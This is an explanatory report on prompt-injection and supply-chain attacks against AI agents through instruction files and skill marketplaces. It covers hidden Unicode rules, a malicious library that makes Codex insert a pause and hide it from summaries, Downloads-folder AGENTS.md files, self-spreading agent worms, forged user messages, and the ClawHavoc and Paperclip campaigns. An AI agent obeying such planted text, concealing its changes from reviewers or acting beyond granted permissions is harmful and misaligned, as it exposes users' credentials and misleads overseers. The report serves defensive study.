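# Security risks of the instruction files that AI agents read, and how to classify them by attack surface

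## What is an agent instruction file, and why does an agent obey it?

An agent instruction file is a text file that an AI agent reads and treats as guidance to follow. An AI agent is a large language model with tools that let it read and write files, run commands, search the web or send messages. It works through a task by choosing one action after another. The model only produces text, including requests for actions. Separate software, called the runtime, loads the instruction files, grants permissions and carries out the actions. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor are widely used runtimes for programming.

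Instruction files exist because a model starts each session afresh. Any information it is given must fit in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. A programmer would otherwise have to explain in every session which command runs the tests and which folder nobody may touch. Instead, the programmer writes this down once, in ordinary language, in a file that the runtime supplies to the model from then on.

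Instruction files are convenient because agents follow them, but this also means that anyone who can edit the file can change what the agent does. The agent acts with whatever access its user has given it, which may include source code, passwords and email. Putting hostile instructions in a file that an agent will read as guidance is called poisoning.

### Project files, skills and web addresses

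The simplest instruction files sit in a project's folder, next to the code. AGENTS.md is the vendor-neutral format. Programmers traditionally use a README file to introduce a project to other people, and the AGENTS.md home page describes the format as a README for agents. The page reports that over 60,000 open-source projects use it. Its sample file is about a dozen lines long and includes a command to install the project's dependencies, a command to run the tests, and a preference for single quotes. The Agentic AI Foundation's project page, *AGENTS.md*, dates the first commit to 19 August 2025.

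Cursor has its own rules files, and Claude Code has CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code starts a session by joining the CLAUDE.md files from the working folder and every folder above it. It adds those in subfolders when it opens something there. Each file can import others, up to four levels deep. A company can also install a single CLAUDE.md for every user of a machine. Recent versions of Claude Code read AGENTS.md by default if a project has no CLAUDE.md, so one poisoned AGENTS.md can now reach users of competing products.

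Runtimes handle conflicts between these files differently. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the closest file takes precedence under the AGENTS.md convention, and an explicit request from the user overrides it. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions in CLAUDE.md files. A rule in a personal file therefore does not reliably protect against a malicious instruction in a project file.

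A skill is a folder that holds an instruction file named SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. An agent loads a skill when a task seems to need it. A project file describes one project, whereas a skill packages a procedure that strangers can reuse, such as filling in a PDF form. Many users install skills from a marketplace, a public catalogue of skills and plugins. Anthropic introduced the format on 16 October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), and it became an open standard on 18 December 2025. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that, a year after the launch, more than 70 agent platforms had adopted the format, authors had published 1 million skills, and users had installed skills nearly 280 million times.

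According to that announcement, Anthropic donated the Agent Skills standard to the Agentic AI Foundation on 22 October 2026. The foundation, a Linux Foundation body that looks after shared standards for agents, listed it that day among four new projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions the transfer together with the standard's December 2025 release, which could suggest that both happened at the same time. The foundation did announce its formation on 9 December 2025, but its founding projects included AGENTS.md and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, and not Agent Skills (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Ten days later, the software developer Simon Willison was still only guessing that Agent Skills might end up there. Willison (2025) also called the specification "deliciously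 tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified", which matters for security because each runtime has to fill the gaps in its own way. Versioned releases and security guidance were still items on the roadmap that Anthropic proposed with the donation.

An external instruction source is a web page or other remote text that an agent is directed to read and follow by an instruction file. Agent Skills' *Specification* has a harmless example at the top, a short note with an instruction to fetch an index of the documentation from a given address before exploring further. People can ignore the note, but an agent that reads the page may well act on it.

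Publishers are now standardizing this route. specification.website's *Agent Skills discovery* describes a draft convention, led by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, under which a website lists its skills in an index at a fixed path. Each entry gives the skill's address and its hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents that changes when they do. Claude gained a similar channel in public beta on 24 November 2026. Servers that offer tools to an agent can now also supply skills, according to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026). But the owner of remote text can change it at any time. Anthropic warns in its product documentation, *Agent Skills*, that even a trustworthy skill can become compromised if the outside material it depends on changes.

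### How a skill loads

A complete SKILL.md can be very short. This one would help an agent write up meetings:

```
---
name: meeting-minutes
description: Turns rough notes into minutes. Use when the user
  asks for minutes or for a write-up of a meeting.
---

# Meeting minutes

1. List who attended, then the decisions, then the open tasks.
2. Give each task an owner and a date. If the notes name no
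   owner, ask the user.
3. For board meetings, follow the layout in references/board.md.
4. Run scripts/check_dates.py on the result and correct any
   date that it flags.
```

The lines between the dashes are the header. The specification requires a name of at most 64 characters, identical to the folder's name, and a description of at most 1,024 characters. Everything below the header is the body, and the specification does not restrict its format.

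The runtime loads this material at three levels, which Anthropic calls progressive disclosure. At startup it copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing text that precedes the user's first message. Each entry takes up about 100 tokens (words or fragments of words), so a user can install many skills without crowding the context window.

Suppose the user then asks for a write-up of the morning's call. The model compares the request with the descriptions, finds that the meeting-minutes skill fits, and opens its SKILL.md with an ordinary file-reading command. The body enters the context only at this point. The specification recommends keeping the body under 5,000 tokens.

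The agent uses supporting files last, and only when it needs them. If the call was a board meeting, it opens board.md; otherwise it doesn't read that file. For the fourth step, the agent runs check_dates.py. Only the script's output enters the model's context, not its source code. That output might be a line reporting that one deadline falls on a Sunday.

Each level leaves an opening for an attacker. A skill's author writes the description that the model uses to select it, and Li and colleagues point out that no mechanism verifies that the body matches that description or stays within it. The official validation tool checks that the header is well formed and follows the naming rules, rather than checking what the skill does. Because the description of every installed skill goes into the system prompt, a hostile sentence there reaches the model even in sessions that never use the skill.

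An agent can run a script without loading its code into the context. Anthropic's documentation presents this as a gain in efficiency, since the code uses no tokens, however long it is. It also means that a script could copy a user's files elsewhere and print "dates OK", and nothing in the context would show the model that the files had been copied. An agent can read a script before running it, but it normally has no reason to.

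### Prompt injection and the missing boundary

An agent follows an instruction file because developers train language models to follow instructions and the runtime places the file's text where instructions normally appear. Li and colleagues describe an activated skill as having operator-level authority, meaning that it ranks with the party that set up the agent, above later requests from the user. The specification does not define this ranking. The authority is better understood as an effect of loading, because the header sits in the system prompt, the body follows as its continuation, and nothing marks either as untrusted. Li and colleagues acknowledge that how a model resolves a conflict between a skill and the user varies with the model and the runtime.

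Agents have a strong tendency to obey these files, but they aren't guaranteed to. Anthropic's documentation describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and advises anyone who must block an action to use a hook, a check that the runtime applies whatever the model decides. A model may therefore ignore a hostile instruction, but it may also ignore a rule written to forbid it.

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow an attacker's instructions by placing them in text that the model reads. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In direct injection, the user writes a prompt to override the developer's limits. In indirect injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in material that the agent reads during ordinary work, such as an email or a web page.

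Most defences against indirect prompt injection assume that instructions and data are different and that software can keep them apart. Some runtimes wrap outside text in special markers that identify it as data for the model. Some developers train models to ignore instructions in tool output. Other defences scan incoming data for sentences that look like commands, on the assumption that data such as an invoice should not contain any. Stricter designs fix the agent's sequence of actions in advance, using only the user's request, so that nothing the agent reads later can add a step.

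Defenses that flag or ignore instructions found in files don't work for instruction files, which consist entirely of instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. A detector that flags commands will flag every line of a legitimate skill. A plan fixed from the user's request alone would exclude the procedure that the user installed the skill to provide. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that the question is now whether the text contains bad instructions, rather than whether it contains any.

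Li and colleagues compare this problem to one that databases once had and largely solved, to show what is missing here. Many programs look up records using a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can change what the query does. A parameterised query prevents this by having the program send the query with a blank in it and the surname separately. Because the two arrive through distinct channels, the database treats the query as the command and the surname as a value to look up, and nothing in the value can become part of the command.

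A database query can keep commands separate from data, such as a surname, that the database should never execute. A skill has no such separation. The model receives the author's instructions and any text the skill draws in while running as one stream of natural language. A separate channel for data would help with text drawn in from outside, but it would do little about a poisoned skill. Users want their agents to follow a skill's instructions, and the poisoned line is written as an instruction and placed among the others.

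Earlier ways of extending a model kept more of this boundary. ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI shut down in April 2024, required each plugin to declare its operations in a typed manifest, a list of permitted calls and the kind of value each accepts. The plugin could do nothing outside the list. MCP also uses typed operations, but with weaker enforcement. A skill replaces the manifest with prose, so people who cannot program can write one, and it can describe a whole procedure instead of only listing calls. Li and colleagues conclude that incremental fixes alone cannot make up for the lost boundary. A runtime can still limit the damage by restricting what a misled agent can do, but this does not make the model harder to mislead.

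It is hard to judge whether an instruction is harmful because that often depends on information outside the file. One test case in *SKILL-INJECT* is a line in a presentation skill that tells the agent to send a backup of each finished document to a central server. This is good practice if the user's company runs the server, but theft if an attacker does. *SKILL-INJECT* therefore includes two policies for each ambiguous case, one that authorises the action and one that forbids it. Either policy gives the agent the information it needs to judge the instruction, but most real users don't provide one.

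The idea for that test came from *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko, 2025), a demonstration dated 24 October 2025, eight days after Anthropic introduced skills. The researchers took Anthropic's own PowerPoint skill and added an instruction to run a backup script after every edit. The script sent the presentation to an outside server. They then asked Claude Code to change one slide. Claude Code requested permission to run Python commands, and they chose the option to allow this and not be asked again. That approval also covered the script, so it ran without another prompt, and Claude Code told the user in its closing summary that it had made a backup.

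The attack worked equally well whether it was placed in the skill's description or its body. In Claude's web version, network restrictions blocked the upload, so the researchers used a weaker variant in which the model showed the user a link containing a password from the slides. The password would leak only if the user opened the link.

The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it succeeds. It also assumes that the user doesn't read the whole skill and grants the standing permission, though both assumptions seem fair for ordinary use. The attack needed only one plausible sentence and an approval that covered more than the user had in mind (the consent gap). It didn't need the elaborate wording that attackers often use to make a model act on text in an email.

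### Five surfaces between author and agent

An attack surface is a point at which an attacker can influence what the agent reads or does, and an instruction file passes through five of them between author and agent. The first is content, the text itself, where someone can write a hostile line. The second is hosting, the code repository, marketplace or web server where the author places the file. Whoever controls that place, or steals the account that does, can replace the file later. The third is transport, the file's route to the user's machine, sometimes through an intermediary's copy, and what arrives may differ from what the author published. The fourth is verification, the checks around installation, which an attacker may be able to satisfy or avoid. These checks may include a scanner, a person's approval, a provenance record (signed evidence of who built or published the file and from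 what source) or a pin, which records the exact version that someone reviewed, usually as a hash. The fifth is the runtime, which loads the text into the model's context and limits what the agent may do with it. These limits differ widely. According to Anthropic's documentation, the same skill has no network access through the Claude API and full network access in Claude Code. A safeguard at one surface can leave the others open. For example, a pin detects changes made after review, but not a hostile line that the reviewer missed. The risk that remains once the chosen mitigations are in place is called residual risk.

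## How do hostile instructions get into a project folder?

Hostile instructions reach a project folder by four main routes. A developer may copy in a shared rules file that an attacker has altered. A software library may write an instruction file while the project builds, or a web page may save one to the disk. A skill or another program may also edit an existing instruction file. In the first case the developer chooses to add the file, but in the other three they may not know that anything in the folder has changed.

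### Invisible characters in a shared rules file

Developers often copy rules files from public Cursor collections, forums and starter kits for new projects instead of writing their own. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes how an attacker could exploit this habit. Karliner's company, Pillar Security, published the attack on 18 March 2025 and called it the Rules File Backdoor.

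The attack depends on invisible characters in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. These include the marks that switch a line between left-to-right and right-to-left text. Many editors display nothing where these characters appear, but the model still receives them. An attacker can use them to encode instructions in a rules file that looks harmless.

Karliner's example file looked like advice on writing web pages, but it contained hidden text that presented a script as a security requirement and forbade the agent to mention it. When the researchers asked Cursor's agent for a simple HTML page, the page it produced loaded the script from a site the attacker controlled, and the agent left the script out of its reply. The same attack worked in GitHub Copilot. A developer who read the page's code could still have spotted the script, because only the instruction was invisible.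 Karliner gives no success rate.

Maintainers of a shared project normally examine an outsider's change as a pull request, a proposal that they can accept or reject. GitHub's review page did not show the hidden characters either, so an attacker could get a poisoned file past a careful reviewer and into a public collection. Once a team accepts the file into its project, it affects every member's sessions, and it often remains in copies that other people make of the project.

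Pillar Security informed Cursor of the risk on 26 February 2025. Cursor answered on 6 March that the risk was its users' responsibility, and kept that position after seeing a more detailed demonstration. GitHub replied on 12 March that users are responsible for reviewing the Copilot suggestions they accept. On 1 May, however, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text.

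The warning helps people who inspect files on GitHub's website, but not someone who pastes a file from a forum straight into an editor. Attackers also don't need hidden characters. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes an attack in which a plausible line in a rules file makes the agent import a package the attacker controls instead of the one the code needs. Reviewers expect package preferences in such a file, so they have little reason to question the line.

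An attacker can also supply the whole folder. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a project that posed as a coding challenge. It contained a settings file that the editor reads when someone opens the folder, and which led to code downloaded from the web. The file first appeared on VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, on 19 March 2026, and no antivirus engine flagged it for several days. Google has linked the file to a threat actor it tracks. The downloaded code also resembled campaigns, frequently attributed to North Korea, that lure IT workers with fake technical tests. The file contained editor settings rather than agent instructions, but an attacker could include a poisoned AGENTS.md in the same folder.

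### A dependency that writes AGENTS.md

Most software projects download and run libraries of other people's code, called dependencies. Like any other program, a malicious dependency can write files, including AGENTS.md. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* demonstrates this on OpenAI's Codex. A later commentary, *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026), gives its publication date as 20 April 2026.

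NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, wrote a tiny Go program that printed "Hello, World!" and used a library the team had made malicious. A developer then asked Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI", and Codex started the task in a new isolated environment where the agent had no internet access.

The library ran during the build. It checked for a setting that marks a Codex environment and wrote its AGENTS.md only if it found one, so a developer who tried the library on an ordinary machine would have seen nothing unusual. The new file stated that its instructions took precedence over the user's. It told the agent to insert a five-minute pause at the start of the program and not to mention the pause in any summary. Codex inserted the pause and, as the file also required, added a comment asking any AI that summarised the pull request to leave it out.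 The resulting summary described only the change that the user had requested.

The poisoned file was easy to miss because Git, the tool that records a project's history, was not tracking it. But the file had also directed Codex to ignore the user's request, so the finished program still printed the old greeting, after a five-minute wait. Anyone who ran the program or read the changed lines would have noticed. The concealment works on a reviewer who approves a change after reading only its summary. That is a real weakness when agents produce more code than people have time to read. A more careful attacker would have let Codex change the greeting as well.

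The demonstration provides less evidence about how long such an attack lasts. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* describes the attack as hijacking every later Codex session in the project, but NVIDIA tested a single task in a fresh environment, with no later session to hijack. On a developer's own computer, though, the file would stay in the folder until someone removed it, even after the developer uninstalled the library.

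### A web page that saves a file to Downloads

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (22 October 2026) describes how the firm's monitoring software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, a malicious package from npm, the public library of JavaScript code. The agent was working in the user's Downloads folder and had taken the instruction from an AGENTS.md file there. According to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026), the file was 13 KB long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Near the end, it presented the installation as part of setting up tools before the user's task.

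The firm's explanation combines two ordinary behaviours. Agents follow the instruction file in the folder where they start, and a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder and set both its name and contents. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a program from the internet, but not for text files, which didn't need such a check until software began to follow instructions in them.

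When the news site BleepingComputer tried the firm's demonstration page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox showed a download notification but saved the file without asking, while Brave asked first (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). The user must then start an agent in the Downloads folder. Gal Weizman, one of the two researchers, told BleepingComputer that people do this to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just downloaded. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a folder it trusts, but Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*).

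The researchers then ran the attacker's own file against Codex. Given any task in the folder, Codex first changed its settings and then installed the package in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests replaced the malware with a harmless program that opens a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, inside an isolated virtual machine. Markovic reports that Codex refuses a short request to install the package, so the document's length and dull tone seem to matter. Because the settings apply to the whole computer, every later Codex session would run the attacker's command in any project, even after the user deleted the AGENTS.md.

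For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md with instructions to make a small settings change, supposedly to use a company's internal gateway. The change would send the agent's requests to a server the attacker controlled. Those requests include the token that proves the user is logged in, so the attacker could take over the account. Claude complied in about half of the attempts. The firm found Claude much harder to fool, but the two rates come from different files with different aims, so they are not directly comparable.

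Such settings already circulate. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra describe two unrelated files on VirusTotal that redirect Claude Code to a third party's server instead of Anthropic's. They do not show that either server's owner stole anything, but the owner could read the prompts and source code that pass through it.

Forever Security reports that coding agents run in the Downloads folder at about half of its customers. In roughly one session in four, the agent opens a real browser. Claude Code alone started more than 1,300 sessions in that folder, according to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code*. These figures probably overstate how common it is to run agents there, because companies that buy agent monitoring are likely to use agents heavily. The firm's note for executives instead describes the half as companies whose employees run these assistants at all. KIberblick's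 *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that Forever Security sells such monitoring, which makes the firm's post partly an advertisement.

The firm could not determine how the file reached its customer's computer. It showed that a web page can deliver such a file, but this does not show that one did so here. The likely harm is also uncertain. David notes that the campaign behind function-color delivers malware to Windows systems, whereas the planted file started the installation through a macOS tool. The evidence so far consists of one hostile file found in the wild and a working demonstration of how others could arrive.

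### Skills and worms that edit standing files

An agent that can write files can usually write to its own instruction files. After reading hostile text once, in a skill or a chat message, the agent can copy it into AGENTS.md and keep following it in later sessions. The copy remains even if the user later deletes the skill.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, built on this principle. It targets OpenClaw, an open-source runtime for agents that run continuously and exchange messages with people and other agents. OpenClaw loads several text files into the system prompt at every start. One is AGENTS.md, which holds the agent's operating rules, and OpenClaw does not check who wrote it. Skills carry less authority than these files, but a skill's setup steps can direct the agent to add text to them, which gives that text the files'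 higher authority.

The worm reaches a new agent through a shared chat channel. An infected agent sends the target a link, recommends a malicious skill from the marketplace, or pastes the hostile text into the chat. If the target doesn't comply at once, the infected agent keeps trying to persuade it. The target then writes the text into two places in its AGENTS.md. The entry in the startup routine makes it run the attacker's command at the start of every session. The entry in the conversation rules makes it pass the worm on whenever it replies in a shared channel.

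Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials with five language models on an isolated network. The attack succeeded in 63% of the trials overall and in 82% of those that used a malicious skill. The attacker's text survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested persistence. Blocking the attacker's command did not always remove the infection, because an agent could refuse to run the command and still store the text and send it to others. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls such an agent an "asymptomatic carrier", because it could become harmful later if its permissions changed.

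OpenClaw already has a sandbox that can break this cycle, a restricted environment that keeps the agent from changing files on the host computer. It reduced full infections to zero in the tests, but none of the 82 public configurations that Zhang and colleagues could analyse had it switched on. An adapted version of the worm worked about as well on Hermes Agent, an independently developed runtime, so the weakness is not limited to OpenClaw's code.

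One agent can also change another's settings. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) demonstrates this with Claude Code and Aider, a second coding agent in the same project. The attacker hides an instruction in the project's history, in a format that resembles Claude Code's own memory files. Claude Code reads the history and inserts a comment into a source file. Aider watches that file for comments addressed to it, so it reads this one and adds a permission to Claude Code's settings. Claude Code can then run the commands that permission covers without asking the user. Each agent makes one small, routine edit, so no single step looks like an attack to the user.

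Criminals have also released worms that plant agent configuration. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes an outbreak that began on 3 June 2026. One part of the worm published 57 malicious packages on npm, while the other placed files directly in GitHub repositories. Withdrawing the packages does not remove those files, so developers who copy an affected project still receive them with the code.

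*The Config File Your Agent Loads Automatically Is the Next Attack Surface* (Callahan, 2026) gives more detail, but it appeared on a machine-written news site, so the details should be treated with caution. By this account, the attacker used a contributor's compromised account to add five files to a Microsoft project called durabletask. Four of them targeted Claude Code, the Gemini command-line tool, Cursor and the editor VS Code, and all four led to the fifth, a program that collects passwords and keys. The commit was falsely dated 2020, which made it look like old work. GitHub then disabled 73 repositories belonging to four Microsoft organisations.

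Only the Cursor file was strictly an instruction file, since it relied on the model to read and obey a rule. The files for Claude Code and Gemini contained hooks, which the runtime executes automatically when a session starts. A better-trained model might refuse a hostile rule, but it can't refuse a hook, because the hook runs without the model's involvement. Both kinds of file reach the developer in the same folder and look like routine configuration.

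### Ordinary files that pass for the user's words

An attacker who cannot alter an instruction file may still get an agent to follow instructions in an ordinary file. The Hacker News (2026) reports an attack hidden in a project's README, which recommends running a security-checking script. When asked to test the project's security, the agent reads the README, treats the script as part of the job and runs it. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder that contains certain configuration files, but a README doesn't trigger that question.

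In a stronger version of this attack, the hostile text imitates a message from the user. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing fake user messages inside tool output, the channel through which an agent receives a web page or an email. Runtimes mark the start of each message with special symbols that outsiders cannot insert, so a model could always work out who sent it. But the tested models relied partly on the style of the text and on imitations of those symbols. In one set of office tasks, Claude Opus 5 carried out a malicious request 28.6% of the time when it came from the user and 29.7% of the time when it came from a forged message. The difference is within the margin of error, so the model was about as likely to obey the forged message as the real user.

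Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) wrongly describes this research as showing role spoofing through CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. The experiments put the forged messages in tool output. The difference matters because text in an instruction file already has authority, so disguising it as a user message adds less. Workloft also says that the security company JFrog counted 42 repositories seeded with hostile AGENTS.md files. Given the other error, this second-hand figure is weak evidence of how common such files are.

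Forged messages can also outlast the file that carried them. When a long session fills the context window, many runtimes have a model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) shows that some runtimes first turn the conversation into plain text, in which a speaker label typed by an attacker looks the same as a real one. The summary can then record a line from a file as the user's instruction, and the runtime passes it back to the model as a genuine user message. Even without a forged label, a note from a README can end up looking identical to a user's request, because the summary has no field for where a statement came from.

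### Is this a new risk?

OpenAI and Forever Security each give a reason why the makers of agents have nothing to fix. After NVIDIA's Red Team reported its Codex demonstration on 1 July 2025, OpenAI asked what risk the attack added beyond that of an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether the developer would see the change. On 19 August it concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", because a malicious library can already run code. Such a library could have inserted the pause without Codex.

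In that case, the agent still opened the pull request, and a misleading summary then made it look trustworthy. An agent may also have access to accounts that a library cannot reach from its build environment. Attackers have also used agents when their own code was already running on a victim's machine. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) describes malware that spread after attackers phished the maintainers of npm packages, and that used victims' own AI agents to help steal credentials. This suggests that the attackers expected to steal more with the agents' help, though it does not show that they did.

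OpenAI's reasoning also applies only when the attacker can already run code. In the shared rules file and Downloads cases, the attacker starts with only the ability to supply a text file, which does nothing by itself. The agent then acts on the file by changing a program or installing a package. This gives the attacker far more power than they started with, and the comparison with a compromised dependency doesn't account for that.

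A planted file does not guarantee harm. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura and Güler, 2026) found that malicious CLAUDE.md files changed the share of secure code by between -8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. Making an agent install a named package seems easier than making it write subtly worse code.

Forever Security argues that an agent that obeys the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as its makers intended, just as a browser is when it displays a phishing page, so there is no bug to patch. A case from Backslash Security partly supports this. The company attacked Codex through an AGENTS.md, and the specific text it used no longer works after a patch. But the patch does little against other hostile text, and the strength of Codex's safety checks still depends on the mode in which it runs.

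The firm is right that correcting a coding error would not close the route, but its conclusion that the vendors have nothing to patch is too strong. Browser makers added warnings about known phishing sites even though displaying a phishing page is not a bug, and makers of agents have similar options. Codex could decline to treat Downloads as a trusted folder. Windows and macOS commonly label files that came from the web, and a runtime could check for that label before it follows an instruction file. The Hacker News counts three patches in six months for injection through Claude Code's configuration files, so Anthropic evidently regards some attacks of this kind as fixable.

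Designers can decide whether an agent obeys its instruction files. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes a runtime called CapScope that treats AGENTS.md and skill files as untrusted, like the README, source code and tool output. CapScope keeps a separate store of permissions for each session and checks the agent's actions against it. The agent can still learn from AGENTS.md which command runs the tests, but it can run that command only if the session's permissions allow it.

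## How do malicious skills reach users through marketplaces?

Most malicious skills reach users as imitations of legitimate ones. An attacker uploads a skill with a familiar name, or a copy of a popular one, and the marketplace lists it, often without review. Users or their agents then install it because it looks useful and popular. Because the victim downloads the file, the attacker doesn't need access to anyone's project folder.

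### From upload to installation

In early 2026, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, the official marketplace for OpenClaw, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy. Any OpenClaw agent could then find and install the skill. OpenAI had required ChatGPT Plugins to pass automated and human checks before they entered its store. Li and colleagues write that the major skill marketplaces require no such review.

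The cloud company Vercel runs another large marketplace, skills.sh. Its listings point to skills in GitHub repositories and show an install command and the number of installations for each. A trending list covers the past 24 hours, so a skill that many people install becomes easier for others to find.

Marketplace users typically see a skill's name, a short description and some sign of its popularity before they read its instructions. An attacker can choose the name and description freely. Antiy found skills called clawhubb and cllawhub, which catch people who mistype the name of the ClawHub marketplace. Another skill posed as ClawHub's official tool for managing skills. It disappeared from ClawHub on 3 February 2026, but a renamed version stayed available and had nearly 100 installations, according to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*.

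A clone is harder to recognise than a misspelt name because it contains everything in the original, so a cautious user who tries it out gets the expected result.

Popularity is also weak evidence of safety. In *Technical Report*, an analysis by the security company Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers can inflate download counts. They saw many malicious skills with significant counts before the marketplace removed them. GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, apply to a whole repository, not to each skill in it. The security firm AIR exploited this in a test by getting its own skill accepted into a repository with about 36,000 stars, as The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports.

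Attackers can also write a skill's description with the agent in mind. A description that covers many kinds of request gives an installed skill more chances to run. Some agents look for new skills themselves. The security company Koi used an OpenClaw bot to help study ClawHub, and Koi's report describes the marketplace as where such bots get new capabilities. When an agent does the searching, the attacker only has to get a model to select the skill for a task, and the user may never look at the listing.

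### ClawHavoc, early 2026

ClawHub launched in January 2026 with fewer than 2,000 skills, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). Antiy dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. It posed as a trading bot for Polymarket, a prediction market. On 31 January, seven accounts released 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account.

Koi disclosed the attack the next day and named it ClawHavoc. Koi had found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and 335 of them used the same method (The Hacker News, 2026). By 5 February, Antiy had counted 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's history, uploaded by twelve accounts. Two of those accounts had uploaded 1,067 of them (90%).

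The attackers typically presented ClawHavoc skills as tools for tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising YouTube videos. A skill's documentation ran to 500–700 lines, and Antiy suspects the attackers generated it with AI. The prerequisites section listed a helper program as required and included instructions for installing it. The helper was malware, and on Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which collects saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

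The agent could make this deception more convincing. Trend Micro, another security company, describes agents that passed the fake requirement on to their users, who then saw a dialogue box asking for the computer's password. A user who would distrust a stranger's download link may accept the same link from their own agent. Antiy argues that technically skilled people were especially exposed because they are used to installing extra components to get AI tools working.

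Other skills on ClawHub didn't need the user's help. One did fetch the weather forecast, but its script also stole the file where OpenClaw keeps its keys for paid AI services.

Antiy's figure of 1,184 covers all the malicious packages it found on ClawHub. Li and colleagues describe a coordinated campaign that "compromised" at least that many skills, but Antiy writes that the relationships between the uploaders need further analysis. Antiy also describes attackers who registered as developers and uploaded their own skills, so for the most part they did not take over legitimate ones.

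The number of victims is even less certain. Tencent reports 247,000 confirmed installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency, but it does not show where these figures come from. It also says that the skills came from twelve compromised publisher accounts, which conflicts with Antiy's description. Antiy's download figure is much smaller and easier to interpret. Sixty packages from one account were still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads in total, an average of 238 each.

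OpenClaw's developers removed malicious skills by hand and let users report others they found. ClawHub now automatically hides a skill after three different users report it. Reporting works only after someone notices a problem, and an attacker with three accounts could presumably use it to hide a harmless skill.

The attacks continued as the marketplace grew. On 16 February Koi reported 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, including some that posed as security scanners. ClawHub later began screening skills automatically and blocking downloads of those it flagged, but Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five unblocked malicious skills between February and May. Trend Micro found that attackers had uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to both ClawHub and a second marketplace, SkillsMP, so removing them from one marketplace doesn't end a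 campaign.

### The Paperclip clones, July 2026

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who cloned the skills of a real product and kept the clones harmless until people had started to install them. On 2 July the attacker created a GitHub organisation with a name close to that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied all of Paperclip's public code into it, including several useful skills.

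By 5 July, skills.sh listed the cloned skills, and one had 2,264 installations. The skill files were still identical to the originals. On 11 July, the attacker added a malicious setup guide in seven places. That day, one skill was eighth on the trending list with 7,800 installations, and six together had 46,600. They were still trending when Zenity Labs noticed them late on 1 August.

The setup guide contained instructions for the agent to download and run the attacker's program, presented as part of the only supported way to install Paperclip. The program looked for more than 100 files that commonly hold credentials, such as keys for cloud accounts and code repositories, and sent what it found to the attacker.

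The clones exploited progressive disclosure. Each main SKILL.md described a legitimate task, and the agent opened the setup guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Some skills in the family contained nothing harmful themselves but referred the agent to another skill that used the guide. A person who read only the SKILL.md of the skill they were installing would have found nothing wrong.

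The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the public library of Python code. Security researchers identified the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, but the skills remained on skills.sh for three weeks after they became malicious. The comparison is fairly direct because the attacker and the kind of malware were the same, and it suggests that monitoring of skill marketplaces was much weaker than that of package libraries. The skills may also have stayed up longer partly because they contained only instructions to fetch the malicious code, while the packages contained the code itself.

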